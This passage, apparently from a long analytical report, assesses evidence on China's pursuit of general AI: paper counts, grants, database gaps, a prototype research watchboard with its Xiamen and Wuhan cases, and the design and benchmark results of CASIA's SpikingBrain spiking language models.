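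Hannas and colleagues also report that foreign involvement is falling. In 2020, Chinese institutions published 110 papers on their own and 25 with foreign partners, a foreign share of about 19 percent. The share then fell slightly each year. Because Chinese institutions published 84 percent of the papers on their own over the whole period, the foreign share must have averaged about 15 percent after 2020. If it had stayed at its 2020 level, there would have been 15 to 20 more joint papers over the following three years. The decline in the corpus is real but small, and a few research groups could account for it.

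Joint work with the United States is at least as common in these collections as in Chinese AI research generally. Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025) reports that Chinese and American scientists wrote 12,200 AI papers together in 2024, twice as many as in 2015, although collaboration has cooled since 2020. These made up 4 to 5 percent of China's AI publications, compared with about 8 percent of the papers in both the cognitive AI and BCI studies. The years and definitions differ, and hand-picked papers may over-represent prominent scientists with foreign contacts. Still, these figures don't suggest that China has kept this research unusually closed.

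### Grants and budgets

The evidence on money is much thinner. The most detailed figures come from the 2022 study, in which Hannas and colleagues listed grants that the National Natural Science Foundation of China made for work combining AI and brain science. They compiled the figures in 2020 from incomplete data.

| Field | Grants, 2018 | Funding, 2018 | Grants, 2019 | Funding, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
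| Brain-inspired AI | 31 | $2,524,531 | 19 | $2,002,811 |
| Connectomics (mapping the brain's wiring) | 18 | $3,959,650 | 11 | $1,398,454 |
| BCIs | 20 | $1,655,108 | 19 | $2,202,753 |
| Total | 69 | $8,139,289 | 49 | $5,604,018 |
| Average per grant | – | $117,961 | – | $114,368 |

The drop between the two years may reflect missing data. The team says the averages are small by American standards, but that local authorities usually match the grants or other funds supplement them. Brain-inspired AI in the narrow sense received only about $4.5 million over the two years.

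The team left two large grants out of the table. One gave $10,224,342 to Luo Qingming for a system to map whole brains, and the other gave $2,800,821 to Li Pengcheng for high-resolution imaging of brain connections. Both men worked at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan. Together, the grants total about $13.0 million, almost as much as the 118 grants in the table combined. Including them would nearly double the average, to about $223,000. The averages in the table therefore describe a typical project reasonably well but badly understate total funding. However, both large grants paid for brain imaging, which is primarily neuroscience, though it may eventually help AI.

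Institutional budgets are larger. Hannas and colleagues reported in 2020 that the Chinese Academy of Sciences began a project to map brain functions in 2012, with 600 million yuan ($84 million) over ten years. That is about $8.4 million a year, roughly the total of the 69 grants of 2018. The academy added brain-inspired AI to the project in 2015. The neuroscientist Christof Koch told Hannas's team in 2020 that the project had so far produced "only modest new scientific insights".

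Hannas and colleagues report that a brain research park that opened in Shanghai in 2018 had a budget of $1.5 billion for brain-inspired AI. That is more than 100 times the total in the grant table. But the park also uses cloned monkeys for brain research, so it is unclear how much of the money went to AI.

Local plans for embodied AI contain even larger numbers, which readers can easily mistake for spending. Beijing's plan for 2025 to 2027 aims for the city's embodied AI industry to reach a value of 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion).

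Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that 30 to 40 percent of what the Chinese government spends on reaching AGI may go to alternative approaches. He based the estimate on the number of funding items in government plans he had collected for 2024 and 2025, which covered large generative models and several kinds of brain-inspired research. He said that no one knows the exact sums.

The number of items can be a poor guide to the amount of money. Suppose a plan lists six projects on language models at 100 million yuan each and four on brain-inspired AI at 10 million yuan each. The brain-inspired projects make up 40 percent of the items but only 6 percent of the money. If they were the more expensive projects, the count would instead understate their share. Grants do vary this much in size, since Luo's was 87 times the 2018 average. Hannas's estimate is therefore good evidence that the state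 funds several approaches, but weak evidence of how it divides its money between them. It also leaves out spending by private companies.

### China's AI research as a whole

All these collections are very small compared with China's total output. Yicai, citing a white paper by two Shanghai research institutions and a division of Springer Nature, reports that China published 273,900 AI papers and other publications in 2024, or 29 percent of the world total. The 2023 corpus averages about 170 papers a year, equal to 0.06 percent of China's 2024 total. Chinese output was much smaller in the past, but 170 papers would still have been less than 0.3 percent of the around 60,000 published in 2015.

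The team looked for good examples rather than every relevant paper, so cognitive AI could make up more than 1 percent of Chinese AI research. The team's corpus shows that the research exists and identifies some of the people who do it, but it cannot show what share of China's scientists or money the research takes up.

Estimates of China's total output also vary. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), ranks China first in AI publications, citations and patent grants. According to China Services Info's *Report affirms China's AI rise*, the survey put China's share of AI papers in 2024 at 17.8 percent and the American share at 7.6 percent. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* puts the American share at 7.3 percent. China leads whether its share is 17.8 or 29 percent, and the difference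 between those two figures probably comes from different databases and definitions of an AI paper.

China's lead is less clear among the most influential papers. Stanford HAI found that the number of Chinese papers among the 100 most cited in AI rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. The American number fell from 64 to 46, China Services Info reports, so the United States was still slightly ahead. In top journals, according to the white paper, American papers received 42.9 percent of AI citations in 2024 and Chinese papers 40.2 percent. The gap between output and citations is wider for patents. China received 74.2 percent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, according to CIW, but American patents receive more than half of the citations from later patents.

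These figures cover all kinds of AI, so they show that China has the scientists to pursue general AI but not how many of them do. They are also weak evidence of who builds the most capable systems. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China, and companies produced more than 90 percent of the world total. Alibaba released 11, but no Chinese model developer outside the universities and state institutes, including Alibaba, appears among the leading institutions in CSET's three paper counts.

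## How much can paper counts prove?

A collection of papers might support four conclusions: that Chinese scientists do research relevant to general AI, that they are doing more of it, that the work is good, and that the Chinese state wants general AI. Each conclusion needs a different kind of evidence, and the CSET studies provide much more for some than for others.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | What the CSET studies supply |
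|---|---|---|
| The research exists | Some relevant papers, judged by a competent reader | Hundreds of papers approved by specialists |
| It is growing | The same search applied to every year | Mainly the embodied AI study, which tracks the use of a phrase |
| It is good | A comparison with work done elsewhere | The team's own impression of the papers and journals |
| The state intends general AI | Plans, budgets and instructions, or signs that the state favours this research over other AI | Policy documents and public statements, with papers as indirect support |

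Paper counts can most easily show that a line of research exists. An analyst who wants to know whether anyone in China works on episodic memory in machines only has to find people who do, however selective the search. The 850 papers in the cognitive AI study are enough to show that such research exists. But CSET also concluded from them that China's claims to be working towards AGI "are genuine and must be taken seriously", which is partly a statement about intention.

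Papers are weak evidence of intention because most of them would exist anyway. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the state is pursuing general AI. The chance of finding papers in all twelve of CSET's categories might be 99 percent if it is, and 95 percent if it is not, because China publishes so much AI research. With these invented figures, finding the papers should raise the analyst's confidence only from 50 to 51 percent.

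Evidence that the state funds this research at the expense of other AI research would be stronger than paper counts. The team recorded whether national bodies had funded each paper and used this in scoring the papers, but it did not report which programmes had paid for the research.

### The team's reply to its critics

CSET says the papers in its 2023 study do not represent Chinese AI research in general, and an obvious objection is that the team chose them because they fitted its thesis. But the team wanted to check claims that Chinese scientists had made elsewhere, so it made sense to look for their papers on the subject. The team would have learned little from a random sample of Chinese AI papers about whether the scientists meant what they said, because most of those papers would have covered routine applications.

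This is a good reply, but it covers only one of the study's four main findings. The other three are that the research has a broad talent base, that it is concentrated in Beijing, and that foreign contributions support it without driving it. All three are measurements, which a selective corpus can distort. If the team knew Beijing's institutes best, for instance, it would have found more of their papers.

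The team acknowledged several limits to its study. Countries do not usually share strategic research, so publications may give only part of the picture. The team lacked the resources to go through all the papers' bibliographies. Modelling human cognition may not be the fastest or most likely path to general AI. The team also said a comparison with other countries' efforts would be useful, although this was not its goal.

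Without that comparison, we can't tell whether 850 papers is a large number. China would look unusual if the same procedure had found 200 American papers, but if it had found 1,500, China would look like one of several countries with an ordinary interest in the subject.

Outsiders also cannot fully check the selection. Another specialist could check the 850 papers for ones that don't belong, but could not tell how many the team had wrongly left out, because the corpus doesn't include the thousands of rejected papers.

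A fixed rule avoids this problem. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), Li, Jin and colleagues used a public classification to sort 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024 into subfields. Anyone with the list of conferences could rebuild most of that collection. However, the rule excludes every paper in a Chinese-language journal, and none of the five subfields corresponds to cognitive AI. A compromise would be to keep the expert selection but have a second specialist judge a random sample of all candidate papers, including rejected ones, without seeing the first verdicts.

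### Finding the same scientists twice

CSET treated the names of the ten most productive authors as further support for its conclusions, because the team had already found all ten in its earlier internet research on advanced AI, before it saw them in scientific journals.

But the team had searched for some of these scientists by name, so it would tend to find more of their papers than of equally productive scientists it hadn't looked up. The team's check on the 20 organisations it had named in 2022 has the same weakness.

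The repeat appearances still have some value, because every paper had to pass a review for relevance. A scientist who talked about general AI but published only on licence-plate recognition would have dropped out. The results therefore show that some prominent advocates of general AI do related research, but not that the team had picked the most important people, because it did not run the same search on scientists missing from the earlier studies.

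The three organisations that did not reappear show how the selection worked. Two were brain-science centres, missing because the team had excluded papers where AI played only a supporting role. The third was Horizon Robotics, a smaller company. The team could have tested this more fairly by counting authors and institutions only in the papers from its initial keyword search, before it searched for anyone by name.

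### Why "70 percent" is an upper limit

The claim that five Beijing institutions account for 70 percent of the corpus has a simpler problem. CSET added up their paper counts:

153 (Peking University) + 152 (CASIA) + 139 (Tsinghua) + 104 (University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences) + 39 (BIGAI) = 587

Dividing 587 by 850 gives 69 percent, which the team rounded up. But a paper that lists two of the five institutions is counted twice in the 587, so 587 is the true number of papers only if no paper lists more than one of them. At the other extreme, if every paper from the other four also listed Peking University, the true number would be 153, or 18 percent of the 850.

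Papers shared between institutions are common in this corpus. The 370 Chinese institutions average 3.9 papers each, which makes about 1,440 appearances across 850 papers, or about 1.7 Chinese institutions per paper.

These five institutions are especially likely to share papers. The University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences belongs to the same academy as CASIA, and CASIA's director, Xu Bo, is also dean of the university's AI school. BIGAI works closely with Peking University and Tsinghua, and one of the ten most productive authors, Yang Yaodong, is at both BIGAI and Peking University. If every paper from the academy's university also listed CASIA, and every BIGAI paper also listed Peking University or Tsinghua, the total would fall by 143, to 444 (52 percent).

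Another approach is to divide the five institutions' appearances by all appearances, which gives 587 out of about 1,440, or 41 percent. That is still a high share for five of 370 institutions. The exact share of papers would be easy to get from the team's spreadsheet by counting each paper once if it lists any of the five.

### What a comparison adds

In *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared AI papers written entirely by authors in China with those written entirely by authors in the United States. They drew on a set of 712,878 AI papers published between 2000 and 2019, taken from DBLP, a computer science bibliography.

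To see whether the two countries studied the same topics, they measured keyword overlap using Jaccard similarity. This is the number of keywords on both lists divided by the number of different keywords across the two lists. If each country has 100 keywords and 40 are shared, there are 160 different keywords and the similarity is 40/160, or 0.25. They used a ratio because the number of shared keywords rises automatically when both countries publish more.

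They then measured the time lag by finding, for each year of American papers, the year in which Chinese papers were most similar. American papers from 2007, for example, most resembled Chinese papers from 2016, a lag of nine years. The lag averaged 5.6 years for 2000 to 2009. It was five years in 2010 and one year in 2015, and had disappeared by 2018.

The last of these results is weaker than it looks because the data end in 2019. American papers from 2018 could match Chinese papers only from 2018 or 2019, so Min and colleagues could not have found a lag longer than one year. For 2015 they could have found a lag of up to four years but found a lag of one year, which is better evidence that China was catching up. They also plotted the similarities by Chinese publication date, which avoids the problem, but the yearly lags they report use the American dates.

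Papers that share keywords can differ in quality, so the team measured quality separately. One measure divides the number of a country's papers in the most-cited fifth by the number expected from its output. If China published 80,000 papers in a year, it would be expected to have 16,000 in the top fifth. If it had 8,000, its score would be 0.5. China's score in AI rose from about 0.5 to nearly 1 over the two decades, while the American score was almost always above 1.5.

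China's position relative to the United States depends on which of these measures is used, which a single count could not have shown. In 2014, China overtook the United States in papers written without foreign partners. It reached similar topics a few years later, but was still behind in highly cited work at the end of the period.

The same approach would work for cognitive AI. An analyst could run CSET's search terms on Chinese and American AI papers and compare the share that matches in each country. If the terms matched 6 percent of Chinese papers and 3 percent of American ones, that would be real evidence that Chinese research puts more emphasis on cognitive AI, but it wouldn't show who chose that emphasis.

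### What the databases leave out

The reliability of such a comparison would depend on its database. Shu, Julien and Larivière (2018), in *Does the Web of Science Accurately Represent Chinese Scientific Performance?*, compared the Web of Science, a widely used international database, with VIP, a large Chinese one. Using papers from 2008 to 2015, they listed roughly the 100 most productive Chinese authors in each database for each of 115 disciplines. On average, only 11 percent of the names appeared on both lists. The figure for technology fields was about the same.

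The two databases cover overlapping groups of scientists. In pharmacology, 84 percent of the leading authors in the Chinese database had also published in journals covered by Web of Science. But most scientists favoured one kind of journal or the other, and few published enough in both to reach the top of each list. An analyst using only one database would therefore name the wrong leaders, or at least miss some.

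Newer databases have not solved the problem. OpenAlex is a free catalogue of research with a particular emphasis on countries where English is not the main language. *Beyond openness* (2025) compares its holdings for 734 Chinese journals with those of a Chinese provider, Wanfang Data. Wanfang lists 6,453,244 articles and OpenAlex lists 1,549,503, or 24 percent as many. For 91 percent of the journals, OpenAlex has fewer than half the articles.

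The gaps also vary over time. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) describes the coverage of China's papers as incomplete and discontinuous compared with that of other countries. If a database adds Chinese journals one year and stops updating them a few years later, a chart of its contents will show a rise and fall in China's output that didn't happen.

All this supports CSET's decision to search Chinese sources directly. It also means that the team's ranking of people and institutions depends on how many papers it took from each language, and its English-language search was much patchier than its Chinese one.

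### Citations from home

Citations are a common measure of quality, but critics suspect that Chinese scientists inflate the figures by citing one another. A Japanese government institute found that 62 percent of citations to China's most-cited papers came from within China, while the equivalent American figure was 24 percent.

Deng, Ma and Liu (2026) argue in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* that much of this gap comes from the size of China's output. If Chinese scientists write 30 percent of the world's papers and everyone chooses references at random, 30 percent of citations to Chinese papers will come from China. A fair test must compare the actual share with the share expected by chance.

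To estimate the latter, they randomly rewired the citations between more than 44 million publications from all fields of science. Each paper kept the same number of references and citations, and its references kept the same publication years. They repeated this ten times and compared the results with the real citations.

More than half of the citations to Chinese papers come from China, and the share is rising, but the share expected by chance has risen faster. Chinese papers still get more domestic citations than chance would predict, as papers from other countries do. China's ratio of actual to expected share is relatively low among the five countries studied and has been falling.

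Both trends can be true. Suppose a country's share of the world's papers grows from 10 to 30 percent, while the domestic share of its citations grows from 30 to 50 percent. The ratio of domestic citation share to paper share falls from 3 to about 1.7, even though the country's scientists now supply a larger share of the citations.

Deng and colleagues work mainly at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and had funding from a Chinese government strategy project, so they have some stake in the result. Their method is sound for showing that the raw percentages don't prove favouritism. But it doesn't show whether citations are a fair measure of quality in AI, because the study covers all of science and doesn't adjust for citation habits in particular fields.

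The problem matters less for CSET's use of citations. The team gave a point to papers in the top half of its own pool, so it compared Chinese papers with each other. That is reasonable for choosing which authors to look up, but a paper in the top half might be mediocre by world standards.

### Work that nobody publishes

Companies are nearly absent from Chinese paper counts. In Shu and colleagues' comparison of two databases, companies employed about 0.6 percent of the most productive authors in each. Min and colleagues note that industry is harder to study because companies are less likely to publish.

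This gap is serious for general AI. In their 2022 study, Hannas and colleagues reported that Alibaba's research academy had announced a very large model in June 2021 and aimed to make it the world's leading AGI model. That is a much plainer statement of intent than most university papers contain, but a count of papers would miss it.

Secret research could also make paper counts misleading. If the state classified its most promising work, the number of papers would fall as the programme advanced, and an analyst who saw only the count might conclude that China had lost interest.

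The papers already found are enough to show that the research exists, even if others are missing. But missing papers make it risky to infer from published work which institutions lead the field or how close any of them is to general AI.

### Can foreigners still read the papers?

Analysts also depend on China for access to what its scientists publish. Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'* (2023) cites an estimate that the CNKI database holds more than 90 percent of the scholarly work published in the country. In March 2023 China's internet regulator imposed new oversight on some of CNKI's material, according to the Society for Chinese Studies Librarians' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023). From 1 April, foreign users could no longer download several types of document, including theses, conference proceedings and patents.

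The South China Morning Post reported in *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily* that libraries in California, Kyoto and Berlin had warned their users that the loss was indefinite. Some scholars feared it would be permanent, but most of it was not. East View, CNKI's foreign distributor, said in *Access to Certain CNKI Content Types Restored* (2024) that conference proceedings were available again by March 2024. Theses in the humanities, education, social sciences and economics were open for testing, but those in other subjects were still closed.

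Access to the rest of the theses returned a month later. CDL's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024), a notice to University of California libraries, described the thesis database as fully restored, and Stanford Libraries also reported that theses were back. East View's list of restored material that April did not include patents.

Academic journals remained available throughout, and foreigners can still read them. Visitors to Japan's National Diet Library can read CNKI's journals and newspapers in full on its terminals, according to the library's guide *中国の雑誌記事・論文の探し方* (国立国会図書館), updated in September 2026. Anyone can search CNKI for free, but the full texts cost money.

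The cognitive AI study would have lacked theses anyway, because Georgetown's library didn't subscribe to them. But the episode showed that Chinese regulators can remove a major source at short notice. It also complicates comparisons over time, because a study from late 2023 might contain fewer theses than one from 2022 even if Chinese students wrote just as many.

### The watchboard

Even a complete record of past papers might give no warning of what comes next. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues tried to address this with a prototype "watchboard", which checks public sources for signs of progress towards general AI and alerts analysts when it finds them. They distinguished watchboarding, which tracks progress towards a defined end, from monitoring, which they called "observation without expectation". Their project fell between the two because nobody agrees on what the end would look like or how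 to measure progress towards it.

The system had a database of Chinese scientists and organisations, and three lists to guide the searches:

- general warning signs, such as bigger budgets, new buildings, concentrations of known researchers, and the "disappearance" of researchers or whole lines of research;
- research areas to watch, such as whole-brain emulation, brain implants and attempts to write or steal an "AGI roadmap";
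- Chinese and English keywords to run against the database, collections of papers, news feeds and the internet.

Looking for researchers who disappear is a sensible way to detect secret work. Many of the other signs, such as bigger budgets, better hardware and new AI safety research, are of little use by themselves because they would appear in any country where AI was growing. The lists also give no threshold for how large a change should trigger an alert.

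The keyword list also contains errors. "Architecture search", a method for designing neural networks, appears as 建筑搜索, which uses the word for building architecture. "Embodiment" appears as 体现, an everyday verb for "reflect" or "express", where robotics researchers would normally write 具身. "Intelligence explosion" has become 知识爆炸, or "knowledge explosion". The list also includes the "relative strength index", a measure used in share trading that has the same initials as recursive self-improvement. The team called the lists a first attempt and invited experts to improve them, but a system running these terms would have missed relevant work and produced many useless alerts.

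### The find at Xiamen

Hannas and colleagues gave two examples of their early monitoring, one they called a success and one they called a failure. The success was at Xiamen University, on China's south-east coast, where the AI researcher Hugo de Garis had run a project from 2008 to 2011 to build an artificial brain. Seth Baum, who surveys AGI projects around the world, had removed the project from his list in 2017.

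The team looked again in 2021 and found that the university had a revived AI institute with an unusually large number of tenured and tenure-track posts. One of its professors had said that the key problem for AGI was the tendency of AI systems to forget old skills when they learn new ones. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, was a visiting professor at a Xiamen laboratory. The university's researchers had also written 93 papers with Tencent, 46 with Huawei and 24 with Baidu.

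The team concluded that Xiamen was probably moving back towards AGI research, if it had ever left. It acknowledged that it had not found a "hot" AGI programme, but said this probably made no practical difference.

The team started with a university it already knew had worked on AGI, which limits what the example can show. It then counted machine vision, pattern recognition and partnerships with big technology companies as signs of a return, but many Chinese universities with a strong computer science department would show some of these. Goertzel's position and the explicit statements about AGI are more specific, but without the same search at a few similar universities, it is hard to say whether Xiamen stood out. The case does show that analysts can quickly build a detailed profile of an institution from public sources once they know where to look.

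### The miss in Wuhan

The team didn't know where to look in Wuhan. When it compiled funding data in 2020, it noticed two unusually large brain-imaging grants to scientists there but treated them as outliers. A professor at a Wuhan university had been organising annual Chinese conferences on AGI since 2016, and a disproportionate number of attendees came from the city's institutes.

The team also missed the opening of a large AI computing centre in Wuhan in May 2021. That month, CASIA, Huawei and a local development zone announced plans for a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform". The team found the pattern "impossible to ignore" only in July, when CASIA announced a general AI project that would use the new centre.

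None of this was secret. The platform had 通用人工智能 in its name, a phrase on the team's keyword list, so a working news alert would have picked it up in May, about two months before the July announcement. The conferences might have given several years' notice, but only to someone who already suspected that they mattered.

Hannas and colleagues saw Wuhan's rise as a reason for better monitoring. They asked whether they could have forecast it with the right data and procedures, and what else they and other observers were missing. Large grants, conferences and computing centres look like obvious signs in hindsight, but other cities may have had them without becoming important for general AI. An analyst needs to count those cities too to know whether the signs are useful.

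Suppose five of 100 cities are about to start a major programme. A watchboard flags four of them, but also 20 of the other 95. It has caught 80 percent of the programmes, but only four of its 24 alerts, or 17 percent, are real. Whether that is good enough depends on how much work it takes to check an alert and how much damage a missed programme would do.

To find the real rates, the team would have to record its alerts as they came in, predict what would happen and by when, and check the results later. It can't get those rates from the two cases, because it chose Xiamen for its history and recognised most of the signs in Wuhan only afterwards.

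## How do brain-inspired models and cognitive architectures work, and what have they achieved?

Counting papers can show who researches brain-inspired AI, but not whether any of it works. The best evidence that bears on this comes from SpikingBrain, a family of language models from CASIA, because its developers compared the models with the ordinary LLMs from which they were built. Other Chinese programmes have produced software for simulating brain functions, a very large brain-like computer and a virtual child, but far fewer measurements.

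### How a spiking neuron works

A unit in an ordinary neural network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number. A spiking neuron keeps a running total, called its membrane potential, and sends out a pulse only when the total reaches a threshold. The simplest common version is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

V(t+1) = βV(t) + I(t)

Here V is the potential, I is the input, and β is the fraction of the old potential, between 0 and 1, that carries over at each step. When V reaches the threshold, the neuron fires and V resets, usually to zero.

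Suppose β is 0.5, the threshold is 1, the potential starts at zero and the input is always 0.6:

- Step 1: 0.5 × 0 + 0.6 = 0.6
- Step 2: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.9
- Step 3: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.05, so the neuron fires and resets

With the same input, the neuron keeps firing at every third step. An input of 1 would make it fire at every step, while an input of 0.5 would never make it fire, because the potential would approach 1 without reaching it. The firing rate therefore reflects the strength of the input, but only coarsely, since inputs of 0.58 and 0.66 both produce one pulse every three steps.

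Pulses can save energy because the receiving neuron doesn't have to multiply. It just adds the weight when a pulse arrives and otherwise does nothing. However, graphics processors (GPUs), which run most AI, work to a fixed clock and gain little when neurons send no pulses. The full saving requires neuromorphic chips, whose circuits stay idle until a pulse arrives.

The threshold also makes these networks hard to train. Developers normally train a network by calculating how a tiny change in each weight would change the network's error, then adjusting the weights accordingly. But if a neuron's potential rises from 0.90 to 0.91, the neuron still doesn't fire, so the calculated effect is zero and developers can't tell which way to adjust the weights. A common workaround is to treat the sudden jump at the threshold as a gentle slope during training.

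Another difficulty is that a neuron's potential at each time step depends on the one before, so a GPU has to compute the steps in order, even though it is best at doing many calculations at once. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) adds that a fixed threshold can leave some neurons silent and others firing too much.

### Turning an LLM into SpikingBrain

The CASIA team avoided most of these problems by starting from a working LLM. They took the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with seven billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), and changed how it handles attention and activations.

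An LLM uses attention to relate each token (a word or part of one) to the tokens before it. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much computation. In half of the layers, the team replaced this with a sliding window that covers only the last 4,000 or so tokens. For a text of a million tokens, that cuts the comparisons in a layer from about 500 billion to about 4 billion. The other layers use linear attention, which compresses everything read so far into a summary of fixed size. This is fast and needs little memory, but the summary can lose details the model needs later.

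The model turns activations, the numbers that pass between layers, into spike counts by dividing each one by a threshold and rounding the result to a whole number. The threshold is the average size of the activations, ignoring signs, divided by a constant, so it adapts to the input. For example, if the activations are 0.2, 0, −0.4 and 1.0 and the constant is 2, the average size is 0.4, the threshold is 0.2, and the spike counts are 1, 0, −2 and 5.

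A neuromorphic chip could then turn each count into a series of pulses. The most compact scheme uses binary, so 5 becomes 101, which takes two pulses over three steps. Negative counts use negative pulses.

SpikingBrain's neuron has little in common with the one described earlier. It has no leak or fixed threshold, and during training it has no time steps, because the calculation happens all at once. Rounding activations to small whole numbers, known as quantisation, is also a standard way to compress ordinary LLMs. Pan and colleagues liken linear attention to human memory, but engineers also use it in models unrelated to neuroscience. "Brain-inspired" fairly describes the source of the team's ideas, but the resulting model is mostly an efficient LLM.

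After the conversion, the team trained the model on another 150 billion tokens. They say this is about 2 percent of what training from scratch would require, which is true of the conversion but leaves out the trillions of tokens Alibaba had already used. The training ran on hundreds of C550 GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX for more than two weeks without interruption. The team also used these chips for a second model with 76 billion parameters. Training on Chinese chips may be the project's most useful result, because American export controls limit China's access to Nvidia's best chips, but it has little to do with the model's brain-inspired design.

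### SpikingBrain's scores and speed

The smaller model lost some of its ability in the conversion. It scored 65.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 74.2 for Qwen2.5-7B. On C-Eval, a Chinese exam-style test, it scored 69.8 compared with Qwen's 81.6. The gaps were much smaller on tests of science questions and everyday common sense. The version trained to follow instructions scored only 42.7 on IFEval, which tests that skill, compared with Qwen's 73.2.

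For the larger model, the team copied parts of Qwen2.5-7B into 16 "experts" and trained the model to select among them, so it uses only about 12 billion of its 76 billion parameters for each token. On several tests, it beat some older models that use more parameters per token, such as Meta's Llama 2 70B. But before instruction training, it scored slightly below Qwen2.5-7B on all five tests the team reported.

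These scores come from versions without spikes. Adding spikes and compressing the weights lowered each model's average score by about 2 percent, so the spikes themselves reduce the scores very little.

SpikingBrain's advantage is speed on very long texts. On 32 Nvidia H100 GPUs, the smaller model took 1.05 seconds to read a million tokens and begin its answer, while Qwen2.5-7B took 27.9 seconds, or 26.5 times as long. The team extrapolated its best-known figure, a speed-up of more than 100 times at four million tokens, because it could not run Qwen on a text that long.

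The advantage shrinks or disappears on shorter texts. In one test on a single MetaX chip, SpikingBrain took 16.0 seconds with 128,000 tokens, while Qwen took 38.5. With 32,000 tokens, SpikingBrain was slightly slower, at 8.5 seconds against 8.0, though with different software it was faster at that length too.

The team credits these gains to its changes to attention, so a developer could get most of the speed without using spikes. The spikes are meant to save energy, but the evidence that they do is an estimate. A standard 16-bit multiplication and addition uses about 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), according to published figures for an older type of chip. SpikingBrain replaces it with an average of 1.13 additions at 0.03 picojoules each, for a total of 0.034 picojoules, or 97.7 percent less.

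But an ordinary LLM can also use 8-bit numbers, which cut the energy needed to 0.23 picojoules. The spikes use about 85 percent less energy than that. The estimate also covers only the arithmetic, and chips use a lot of energy moving data.

The paper has since appeared in a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, as *SpikingBrain* (2026).

### The 2026 successor

Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpikingBrain2.0*, repeated the conversion with a newer parent model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Before choosing which layers to change, they replaced the attention in each of the 36 layers in turn and measured how much this harmed the model. The nine most sensitive layers now use a method that selects the most relevant blocks of text and computes attention exactly for those. Another 26 layers use an improved form of linear attention, and the last layer keeps standard attention.

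The new model needed 14 billion tokens of further training before it learned to follow instructions, less than a tenth of what its predecessor used. The team trained it on Nvidia A100s this time, so it provides no new evidence about Chinese chips.

The comparison with its parent is unusually direct, because both models began with nearly the same weights.

| Test | SpikingBrain2.0 | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
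| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.1 | 72.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 68.8 | 81.0 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 81.0 | 89.2 |
| Harder maths (MATH) | 52.3 | 72.3 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Long documents (LongBench, up to 32,000 tokens) | 37.0 | 40.0 |
| Maths contest, 2024 (AIME) | 46.7 | 76.7 |
| Maths contest, 2025 (AIME) | 43.3 | 73.3 |

The last two rows compare versions trained to reason step by step. The AIME is an American contest for strong school pupils, with 30 problems a year, so the 2024 scores are equivalent to 14 problems solved against 23. SpikingBrain2.0 reached its scores only after extra training in which a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B corrected its answers. Before that, it scored 33.3 on the 2024 contest and 23.3 on the 2025 one.

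Pan and colleagues attribute the AIME gap to a shortage of equally hard problems in their training data. That is plausible, since the reasoning model scored within a point of Qwen on general knowledge and slightly higher on MATH. They could test this explanation by giving an unconverted Qwen the same training and seeing whether the gap remains.

The model is also worse than Qwen, its parent model, at some of the work it was designed for. On RULER, another test of handling long texts, an early version scored 50.9 with 32,000 tokens, while Qwen scored 62.3. The model can process far more text than Qwen in the same time, but it makes less use of that text, at least at lengths where both models can be tested.

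This time the team measured the speed-up at four million tokens instead of extrapolating it. SpikingBrain2.0 took 46 seconds to begin its answer and Qwen took 471, a speed-up of about 10. The team also ran SpikingBrain2.0 on ten million tokens, which took almost 110 minutes on eight A100s. On the same hardware, Qwen runs out of memory at four million.

The new evidence on energy is also better, though less favorable. The team designed a circuit for the spiking calculations and simulated it in detail alongside an ordinary 8-bit circuit. The spiking circuit was 71 percent smaller and used 47 to 48 percent less power. For the first model, the estimated energy saving over 8-bit arithmetic was 85 percent. Power is energy per second, and the spiking circuit takes in each number as a series of pulses, so it may take longer to finish the same job. If it does, its energy saving would be smaller than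 its power saving, or zero.

*一支青年团队的“非主流”探索* (Zhao, 2026), a profile of the team in China Science Daily, overstates some of these results. It reports that the first model generated text 4 to 15 times faster on a phone. The 2025 paper describes that test as using software for mobile devices, but the processor was an Intel desktop chip. The profile also reports the 100-fold speed-up without qualification.

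Li Guoqi, who leads the team, was more cautious in the same article, saying the hardest part was knowing that the approach was valuable while having to admit that it was still far from really working. The team's original idea was to make each artificial neuron much more complex, like a biological one, instead of adding more simple ones. In 2024 the team won long-term state funding for a project whose title includes the phrase "brain-inspired general intelligence large model".

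Li's larger idea is that neurons with richer dynamics could lead to general AI. The published models don't test this, because the team had to remove most of the neuron's dynamics to make it trainable. They do show that an LLM can still work after being converted to a more efficient design. The team's next goals include copying the brain's several levels of memory and designing its own chips.

### BrainCog: software for building brain functions

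BrainCog, a software platform led by CASIA's Zeng Yi, stays closer to biology. Researchers use it to build spiking networks and simulate brains. It supplies ready-made parts, including several kinds of neuron, models of brain areas and learning rules. Zeng and colleagues described it in the journal *Patterns* in 2023.

One of the learning rules, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a connection if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens it if the sending neuron fires just after. Each connection can therefore learn from the activity of the two neurons it joins, whereas training an LLM requires calculating the whole network's error.

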